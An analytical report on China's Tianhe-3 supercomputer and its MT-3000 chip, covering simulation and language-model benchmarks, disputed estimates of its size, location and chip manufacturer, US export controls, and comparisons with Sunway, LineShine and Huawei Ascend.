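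Han and colleagues changed the method for simulating how the steel of a reactor vessel becomes brittle over decades as atoms move into vacancies, the empty places in the metal's crystal lattice. The conventional program lists every jump that could happen next, calculates how likely each one is and picks one at random, which involves irregular memory access and little arithmetic. Their program, AtomWorld, instead uses a small neural network to choose the jumps from the arrangement of nearby atoms. Because every atom uses the same network, the program can reuse the weights and combine many small matrix–vector products into one large matrix multiplication, which the MT-3000 handles well.

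Han and colleagues ran AtomWorld on 256 to 8,192 nodes of Tianhe-3, with one MT-3000 per node. With 32 times as many nodes, the same problem ran 29.4 times as fast, an efficiency of 92%. When the problem size grew with the number of nodes, efficiency was 93%. High efficiency is fairly easy to get with this design, because the program divides the vessel into hundreds of thousands of small blocks that never exchange data during the simulation, so adding nodes adds almost no communication. Both efficiencies are also relative to Tianhe-3's own performance on fewer nodes, not to another machine's. The reported speedup over the conventional method, 162 to 452 times, is for an Nvidia A100 GPU, and there is no equivalent figure for the MT-3000.

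### Language models

The MT-3000's multiply-accumulate units handle 64-bit (FP64), 32-bit and 16-bit (FP16) floating-point numbers, as well as integers. FP16 matters most for AI because language models tolerate low precision and smaller numbers take less memory and bandwidth. The MT-3000 runs FP16 at about four times its FP64 rate. The Matrix-2000 had no 16-bit arithmetic. NUDT's description does not mention bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a wider range that is common in training, or the 8-bit floating-point formats of newer AI chips.

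When a language model writes text, it first processes the whole prompt at once and then generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The first phase mostly multiplies large matrices. In the second, the chip has to read all the model's weights for each new token. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes in FP16, and an MT-3000 can read that about eight or nine times a second. To generate text quickly, it has to serve many requests together, so that each reading of the weights produces a token for each one.

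Lu, Luan and colleagues designed THInfer, an inference program for the chip, to cope with this shortage. They calculated that a cluster needs 135 multiply-accumulates per byte to stay busy in 32-bit arithmetic, but the best tile that fits in one array's memories allows only about 15. THInfer therefore keeps part of the input in the shared memory and broadcasts each block of weights to all 24 arrays, so that one fetch from DDR4 serves the whole cluster. It also merges small steps into the matrix multiplications next to them, which avoids sending intermediate results to DDR4 and back. Finally, it assigns the two phases to separate groups of clusters with a limited buffer between them, and the first group pauses if the buffer fills up.

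They added these techniques one after another on 12 clusters, the equivalent of three chips, running a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The unoptimized program produced 1 token per second. Hand-written FP16 routines raised this to 21, and merging steps brought it to 26. Batching requests, with the model's layers spread over several clusters, gave 124. Splitting individual layers between clusters as well gave 312, and separating the two phases added only 3% more. (It helped a 13-billion-parameter model much more, by 60%.)

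Lu, Luan and colleagues then compared the MT-3000 with Nvidia's V100S and A800 GPUs, using enough chips on each side to match peak FP16 performance. With 512-token prompts, ten MT-3000s generated 975 tokens per second, compared with 584 for one A800. Eight MT-3000s generated 781 tokens per second, compared with 481 for two V100S cards.

However, the match was not equal, because the paper's formulas count a multiply-accumulate as one operation, while Nvidia's specifications count it as two. By the usual count, the MT-3000's FP16 peak is about 65 teraflops rather than the listed 32.4, so the MT-3000s had twice the peak arithmetic speed of the GPUs. THInfer's speed grew in proportion to the number of chips, so an equal match would have roughly halved its results. Five MT-3000s would generate about 490 tokens per second, and four about 390. The GPUs would then be ahead by about a fifth.

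The GPUs would probably be further ahead with better software. The comparison used DeepSpeed and Accelerate on them and left out vLLM, a rival program that Lu, Luan and colleagues credit with improving throughput two to four times. They also report that a 70-billion-parameter model ran on the MT-3000s while the GPUs ran out of memory. But the model's weights alone take up 140 gigabytes in FP16 and the GPUs had 64 or 80 gigabytes in all, so a few more cards would have fixed the problem.

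An A800 has about five times the peak FP16 performance of an MT-3000 and sixteen times its memory bandwidth. Neither the A800 nor the V100S was a recent product by 2026. The gap in FP16 performance is uncertain, because the MT-3000's peak of 65 teraflops requires a clock speed of nearly 1.8 gigahertz. Lu, Ma and colleagues report that speed, but NUDT's published speed is 1.2 gigahertz, which would give a peak of about 44 teraflops. The chips in the later machine may run faster than those in the prototype. If so, their FP64 peak would be above 16 teraflops and they would probably use more than 256 watts, but NUDT has published neither figure for those chips.

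Training a model needs more communication than running one, so the slow transfers between clusters slow it down more. Splitting a layer between clusters made training about 20% slower in two tests, so the training program in *LifeTrain* mostly gives each cluster whole layers. It also schedules transfers for when the clusters would otherwise be waiting. On 256 clusters, or 64 chips, it trained a 7-billion-parameter model at 29,070 tokens per second. Eight A800s reached between 20,914 and 25,702, depending on the software. Lu, Ma and colleagues offer this as an indication of scale, not a strict comparison, but it suggests that one A800 does the work of about seven MT-3000s.

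With four times as many clusters, the program reached 112,791 tokens per second, 97% of what perfect scaling would give. At that speed, 256 chips would need about 103 days to train the model on a trillion tokens. Lu, Ma and colleagues also fitted a 70-billion-parameter model onto 24 chips for a short test, where it trained at 233 tokens per second.

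## How large is Tianhe-3, and who manufactures its chips?

Tianhe-3 has never appeared on the TOP500 list. Tom's Hardware's *China Publishes Its Own Top 100 Supercomputer List* reports that China's exascale machines are also missing from the country's own 2023 ranking, and attributes their absence from the TOP500 to fear of further US sanctions. Public estimates of Tianhe-3's peak performance range from about 1.3 to 2 exaflops, and come from a rumor and from researchers who have run programs on the machine.

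### 110,000 chips or 160,000?

In February 2024 The Next Platform repeated a rumor that Tianhe-3 had a peak of 2.05 exaflops and had reached 1.57 exaflops on LINPACK. It estimated that the machine had about 160,000 chips by dividing the rumored peak by 12.87 teraflops, its mistaken figure for each chip's peak. At the correct figure of 11.6 teraflops, 160,000 chips would provide only 1.86 exaflops. The chip count isn't independent evidence of the machine's size, because The Next Platform derived it from the rumor.

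In April 2026, Han and colleagues, who simulated reactor steel on Tianhe-3, reported that it had "more than 110,000 nodes" and a peak of 1.6 exaflops. These figures don't agree with each other either, since 110,000 chips at the 11.5 teraflops they list come to 1.27 exaflops. For either published peak to be right, the number of nodes or the speed of each chip would have to be different.

| Peak of the machine | Chips needed at 11.6 teraflops each | Clock speed needed with 110,000 chips |
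|---|---|---|
| 1.6 exaflops | 138,000 | 1.5 gigahertz |
| 2.05 exaflops | 177,000 | 1.9 gigahertz |

A faster clock would explain most of the discrepancy. At the 1.8 gigahertz that Lu, Ma and colleagues report, each chip's peak would be about 17.4 teraflops. *Heterogeneous Programming and Optimization of Gyrokinetic Simulation Code on Tianhe Supercomputer*, a fusion study by Li, Li and colleagues (2025), gives the chip's theoretical ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic as 145 operations per byte. At the usable bandwidth of 120 gigabytes per second, that is also 17.4 teraflops, which indirectly suggests the same clock speed.

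At this speed, about 118,000 chips would provide 2.05 exaflops, which is consistent with "more than 110,000" chips. The 1.6-exaflops figure might then be the rumored LINPACK score, rounded up and mislabelled as a peak. This would fit nearly all the evidence, but it is a reconstruction. Li and colleagues don't explain how they arrived at 145, and both studies have authors from Beihang University, so the two pieces of evidence may come from the same source.

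The rumored figures imply a LINPACK efficiency of 77%, which is a little high. NUDT measured 82% on 1,024 chips and expected about 75% from a system of 100 cabinets. The Next Platform's description implies 128 or 256 chips per cabinet, so NUDT's forecast was for 25,600 chips at most. Tianhe-3 would have had to exceed the forecast efficiency with more than four times as many chips.

The node count is the best-supported figure because it comes from people who used the machine. At NUDT's published clock speed, that count gives a peak of about 1.28 exaflops, and a higher peak is plausible if the chips run faster. A machine with 177,000 chips at the published speed is the least likely version, because at 256 watts each the chips would draw about 45 megawatts before counting the network or cooling, compared with 28 megawatts for 110,000 chips.

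No published run comes close to using the whole machine. Han and colleagues' largest run, on 8,192 nodes, used about 7% of it and simulated 409,600 blocks of steel with 844 billion atoms each. They used all or nearly all the nodes on two smaller Chinese machines, ORISE and Tecorigin. Li and colleagues used 3,840 nodes of their MT-3000 system for the fusion program. At the published speed, 8,192 MT-3000s have a peak of 95 petaflops, slightly less than Tianhe-2A's, so these runs alone would not prove that an exascale machine exists.

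Asia Times (2023) reported that Tianhe-3 had passed one exaflops by 2021, according to data sent to the judges of the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for supercomputing research. But the article said the same of Sunway TaihuLight, which scores 93 petaflops on LINPACK. It evidently confused TaihuLight with its successor, so it adds little evidence about Tianhe-3's speed.

### Is Tianhe-3 in Guangzhou or Tianjin?

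Tianhe-3 is probably in Tianjin, where The Next Platform placed it in a chart in November 2023. On 6 December the national supercomputing centre in Guangzhou unveiled a machine called Tianhe Xingyi, and The Next Platform concluded that this was very likely Tianhe-3 under another name and that its chart had been wrong.

The clearest evidence is a procurement notice from earlier in 2023, which The Next Platform quoted when Xingyi appeared. The buyer wanted 360,000 node-hours on MT-3000 processors to test software for calculating wind fields, and listed Tianjin's "Tianhe new generation system" as the only available source. The notice establishes that Tianjin had MT-3000 nodes, but not that it was the only site with them. Buyers write such notices to justify skipping competitive bids, so they have a reason to overlook alternatives, and Guangzhou might have had a machine that was not yet open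 to customers. Li and colleagues, most of whom work at the Tianjin centre, also ran their fusion program on the "new-generation" Tianhe. Asia Times likewise puts Tianhe-3 in Tianjin and treats Xingyi as a separate machine.

Official descriptions of Xingyi seem to describe a different kind of computer. Ma (2023), in *国家超算广州中心发布新一代国产超算系统*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, compares its general-purpose CPU performance, network and storage with Tianhe-2's, and mentions "high-performance multi-core processors" but no accelerators. The Chinese word for the improvement, *beizeng*, can mean doubling or a severalfold increase, which is why some English reports said Xingyi was only twice as fast as its predecessor. Chen Zhiguang, deputy director of the Guangzhou supercomputing centre, withheld the specifications, but Asia Times reported his estimate that Xingyi had about five times Tianhe-2A's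 "general computing power".

If Chen meant CPUs alone, his claim implies about 38 petaflops, five times the 7.5 petaflops of Tianhe-2A's Xeons, but the CPU cores in 110,000 MT-3000s would supply only about 14. If he meant the whole machine, the total is about 500 petaflops, less than half the lowest estimate for Tianhe-3. Neither reading fits these figures unless the centre deliberately understated Xingyi's performance. Some Chinese commentators suspected it was keeping quiet to avoid more sanctions.

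Tianhe-3 is therefore most likely the Tianjin machine, and Xingyi is probably a separate one whose processor is unknown. The rumored 2.05 exaflops also refers to the Tianjin machine, because The Next Platform published that figure before outsiders had heard of Xingyi.

Han and colleagues do not say where Tianhe-3 is. It could be in Guangzhou, since one of them is at Sun Yat-sen University there. HKUST's *“Tianhe Xingyi” application introduction and training seminar*, a notice inviting Hong Kong researchers to use the machine, links Sun Yat-sen to the Guangzhou centre. The centre reportedly upgraded Xingyi in 2025 and could have added MT-3000s then.

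### Which factory made the chips?

In 2017 NUDT told Dongarra that the Matrix-2000 was a Chinese-made chip but would not disclose the manufacturing process. Nothing else about its manufacture is on record.

There is even less information about who manufactures the MT-3000. In an abstract that The Next Platform reprinted, NUDT describes the chip as "entirely designed and implemented" by the university, which doesn't identify the manufacturer. The Next Platform guessed that it was SMIC, China's largest foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs). It doubted that SMIC could fit so many transistors on one piece of silicon at 14 nanometres, so it considered a 10- or 7-nanometre process, or a package of several smaller pieces called chiplets. However, the published layout appears to show a single piece.

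SMIC could plausibly have made the MT-3000 at 14 nanometres. The best reason to suspect a finer process is the chip's large on-chip memories, which together hold about 294 megabytes, or 2.5 billion bits. A memory cell on a 14- to 16-nanometre-class process takes up roughly 0.07 square micrometres, so the cells alone would need about 170 square millimetres. Their supporting circuits might need as much again. Standard lithography machines can print a chip of about 850 square millimetres, which leaves room for the cores.

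The MT-3000's energy efficiency isn't enough to identify its manufacturing process. According to Lu, Luan and colleagues, the chip does 62% more double-precision arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's V100, which is made on a 12-nanometre process. A finer process could explain the difference, but so could the MT-3000's slow clock and simple cores.

Laboratories can often identify a chip's manufacturing process by opening the chip and measuring its structures. TechInsights' *Loongson 3A6000 CPU Digital Floorplan Analysis*, for example, traces a Chinese desktop processor found on a PC motherboard to what is likely SMIC's 12-nanometre process. NUDT's Matrix-2000 and MT-3000 are installed in supercomputers at national centres, and no comparable analysis of either chip is public.

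### Phytium's chips from Taiwan

Phytium, the Tianjin company behind the FT-2000+, based its processors on NUDT's own CPU work, but the Taiwanese foundry TSMC manufactured them. The Chinese CPUs in the Tianhe-3 prototype were therefore very likely made in Taiwan, so calling them "domestic" can be misleading. TSMC stopped accepting new orders from Phytium in April 2021, after the US Commerce Department put Phytium on the Entity List.

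NUDT's listing had not prevented this, because US export rules at the time generally did not cover a chip made in Taiwan with little American content, even if its designer used American software. For the same reason, the listing did not automatically stop foreign foundries from making chips for NUDT itself.

Phytium's case is weak evidence of who made the MT-3000, because Phytium was a separate company with its own contracts and was listed six years after NUDT. A foreign foundry could have produced some of the chips before the rules tightened, since The Next Platform estimated that NUDT designed the MT-3000 around 2020 and installed it by early 2022. But there is no public evidence of such an order, and TSMC would have had to accept a military university, or someone acting for it, as a customer.

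In October 2022 the Commerce Department extended its controls to foreign factories in two ways that affect NUDT. First, a foreign foundry now needs a licence to supply chips to 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List, including NUDT and Phytium, if it uses American technology, software or equipment covered by the rule, as every advanced foundry does. Second, the department restricted chips for any Chinese supercomputer, whoever buys them. It defines a supercomputer as a system with a peak of at least 100 petaflops in FP64, or 200 in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). About 8,600 MT-3000s reach the FP64 threshold. NUDT therefore cannot legally avoid the licence requirement by ordering through an unlisted company.

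The 2022 rules also restrict the supply of American equipment to Chinese factories that make logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, and they restrict American engineers' work for those factories. The United States had already put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020. If The Next Platform's dates are right, the 2022 rules came too late to stop the first installation of Tianhe-3, but they make replacements and any successor harder to produce.

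### How independent is the machine?

NUDT's strongest claim to independence is its accelerator design, which follows its own line of signal processors. But the software usually used to lay out advanced chips comes from American companies, and it is unclear which tools NUDT used. The MT-3000's 16 CPU cores are probably Arm cores, as The Next Platform assumes. Arm is a British company that licenses its instruction set, the basic commands a processor executes. Losing a licence could make it harder to develop the next chip, though finished chips would still work.

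DDR4 memory is easier to obtain because it is a standard product made in several countries, including China, although Tianhe-3's supplier is unknown. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips beside the processor, would have eased the MT-3000's worst bottleneck, its low memory bandwidth. But when NUDT designed the chip, almost all HBM came from South Korean and American companies. NUDT may have accepted the low bandwidth partly to avoid relying on foreign suppliers, though it has not given that as its reason.

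The network is from NUDT's own TH-Express family. The Next Platform believes, based on rumors, that an early version was a modified form of InfiniBand, an industry-standard network. Fang and colleagues built the programming tools at NUDT, and the university's Kylin operating system is based on Linux. Linux has contributors all over the world, but its code is open, so a foreign supplier can't simply withhold it.

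Phytium has also survived the loss of TSMC, at least to some extent. NUDT's *比价文件* (2026), a request for price quotes dated 16 April, specifies a portable server with a 32-core Phytium S5000C, DDR5 memory and the Kylin system. The request covers only one server and doesn't identify the processor's manufacturer, but it suggests that Phytium could still offer a modern CPU five years after the listing.

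China remains most dependent on other countries for manufacturing equipment. Even if SMIC made every MT-3000, the chips would still rely on foreign technology, because SMIC's advanced production lines were built around imported machines, including lithography systems from the Dutch company ASML. Chinese toolmakers have replaced only some of this equipment.

### Sunway, LineShine and Ascend

Of China's other exascale designs, the new Sunway machine in Wuxi is the closest to Tianhe-3. Its SW26010-Pro processor also combines managing cores with many simpler computing cores on one chip, and is reportedly made on a 14-nanometre process. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) gives the chip a peak of 13.8 teraflops. That is more than the MT-3000's published peak, so arithmetic speed alone cannot justify The Next Platform's doubts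 about 14 nanometres.

LineShine, in Shenzhen, has no separate accelerators. It took first place on the TOP500 in June 2026 with 2.198 exaflops on LINPACK (Xinhua, *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture*, 2026). It kept first place in November (Shilov, *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, 2026). Its chief designer is Lu Yutong, who presented the Matrix-2000 in Frankfurt in 2015 and was running the Guangzhou centre when it unveiled Xingyi.

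| | Tianhe-3 | New Sunway | LineShine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | MT-3000 | SW26010-Pro | LX2 |
| Peak per chip | 11.6 teraflops, as published | 13.8 teraflops | about 60 teraflops |
| Number of chips | more than 110,000 | 107,520 | 45,360 |
| Peak of the machine | 1.3 to 2 exaflops | 1.5 exaflops | 2.7 exaflops |
| LINPACK | 1.57 exaflops (rumored) | about 1.2 exaflops (unofficial) | 2.198 exaflops |

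*CerebroSim* (2026), a brain simulation that ran on LineShine, describes the LX2 as a chiplet-based processor with 304 Arm cores. Each core has its own vector and matrix units, so heavy arithmetic doesn't have to move to another kind of core. Each LX2 also has 32 gigabytes of HBM with a bandwidth of about 4 terabytes per second. The LX2 has to do about 15 operations per byte to stay fully busy, compared with 57 for the MT-3000 even at its full rated bandwidth. Programs that do little arithmetic on each number should therefore reach a much larger share of peak speed on the LX2 than on the MT-3000, if their data fit in the HBM.

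The LX2's manufacturer is as unclear as the MT-3000's. In a report on LineShine, Dongarra (2026) dates the start of hardware development to 2023, after the US rules on supercomputer chips had taken effect, but doesn't name the factory or the process. China is willing to publish a LINPACK score again, but it hasn't said who makes the processors.

Huawei's Ascend chips serve a different market from the MT-3000. Huawei designs them mainly for the low-precision arithmetic of neural networks, while NUDT designed the MT-3000 for FP64 simulation and supports AI as a second use. Customers can also install Ascend chips in their own computer rooms. According to HKUST(GZ)'s *Trial Operation of the HPC Domestic Cluster (Phase IV)*, the university's Guangzhou campus was to start using 384 Ascend 910C chips, each with 128 gigabytes of memory, in February 2026. By contrast, the wind-field researchers who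 needed MT-3000s in 2023 had to rent time on them in Tianjin.
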